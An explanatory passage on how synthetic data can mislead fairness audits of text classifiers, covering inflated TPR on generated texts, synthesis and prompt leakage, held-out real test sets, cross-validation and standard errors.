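Suppose a classifier has a TPR of 0.80 in group A and 0.70 in group B, on real and generated texts alike. The developer adds generated texts for group B to the training data. The new classifier recognises 72 per cent of group B's real favourable texts and 90 per cent of the generated ones, while its TPR in group A is unchanged. On an audit cell with 30 real and 75 generated texts, group B's measured TPR is now

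(30 × 0.72 + 75 × 0.90) / 105 = 0.85

The gap seems to have gone from ten points to five points in group B's favour, but on real texts it has only shrunk to eight.

The effect on accuracy can be large. In the German credit data, the synthetic-only classifier had an accuracy of 0.772 on GReaT's records, well above the 0.737 for downsampled real data, but only 0.695 on real people. Its odds gap was 0.116 on GReaT's records and 0.033 on real people, so an audit on generated records can also make a classifier look less fair than it is.

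A second leak occurs when the generator has seen the test examples. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) calls this "synthesis leakage". *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020) explains that generating records before splitting the data can put records very similar to test records into the training set, and the classifier then scores well by memorising them. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reports that more than 20 studies on predicting preterm birth had near-perfect scores, which fell sharply once researchers split the data first. Of the 71 papers on oversampling methods it reviewed, 34 confirmed that resampling was limited to the training data and 36 gave no information.

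The same thing can happen with prompts. *The Synthetic Imputation Approach* (2025) fills scarce categories by showing GPT-4o five random examples for each new text. If a developer drew these examples from all 30 of group B's favourable texts and then tested the classifier on some of those 30, the training set could contain paraphrases of test texts.

### Keeping a real test set

To prevent both leaks, the developer should test on real texts that neither the generator nor the classifier has used. The developer has to set these texts aside before generating anything, as *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) does. Prompt examples, similarity thresholds and label filters should come from the training split. Reposts and near-copies of a text should be in the same split as the original.

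When real texts are scarce, setting some aside for testing gives an imprecise estimate. If the developer sets aside half of group B's 30 favourable texts, only 15 are available for testing, and at a TPR of 0.7 the standard error is 0.12. Cross-validation allows all 30 to be used for testing. The developer divides them into five batches of six, and for each batch generates texts and trains a classifier using only the other 24. Each real text is then tested once on a classifier trained without it, and the standard error falls to about 0.08. The developer has to repeat the generation five times, and the result describes the training procedure rather than one finished classifier.

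Testing the old and new classifiers on the same real texts makes the comparison more precise, as with the rewritten pairs. But if balancing corrects four of the 30 labels and makes one correct label wrong, the TPR rises by 10 points with a standard error of about 7 points, so the rise could be due to chance.

A developer who uses cross-validation to choose how many texts to generate needs a separate test set to measure the final gap. The smallest of many measured gaps is usually small partly by luck, so it understates the real gap. Ma and colleagues used cross-validation in this way and measured the final gap on separate data. An outside auditor should also ask which generator the developer used, and keep the audit texts private so that developers cannot train on them.
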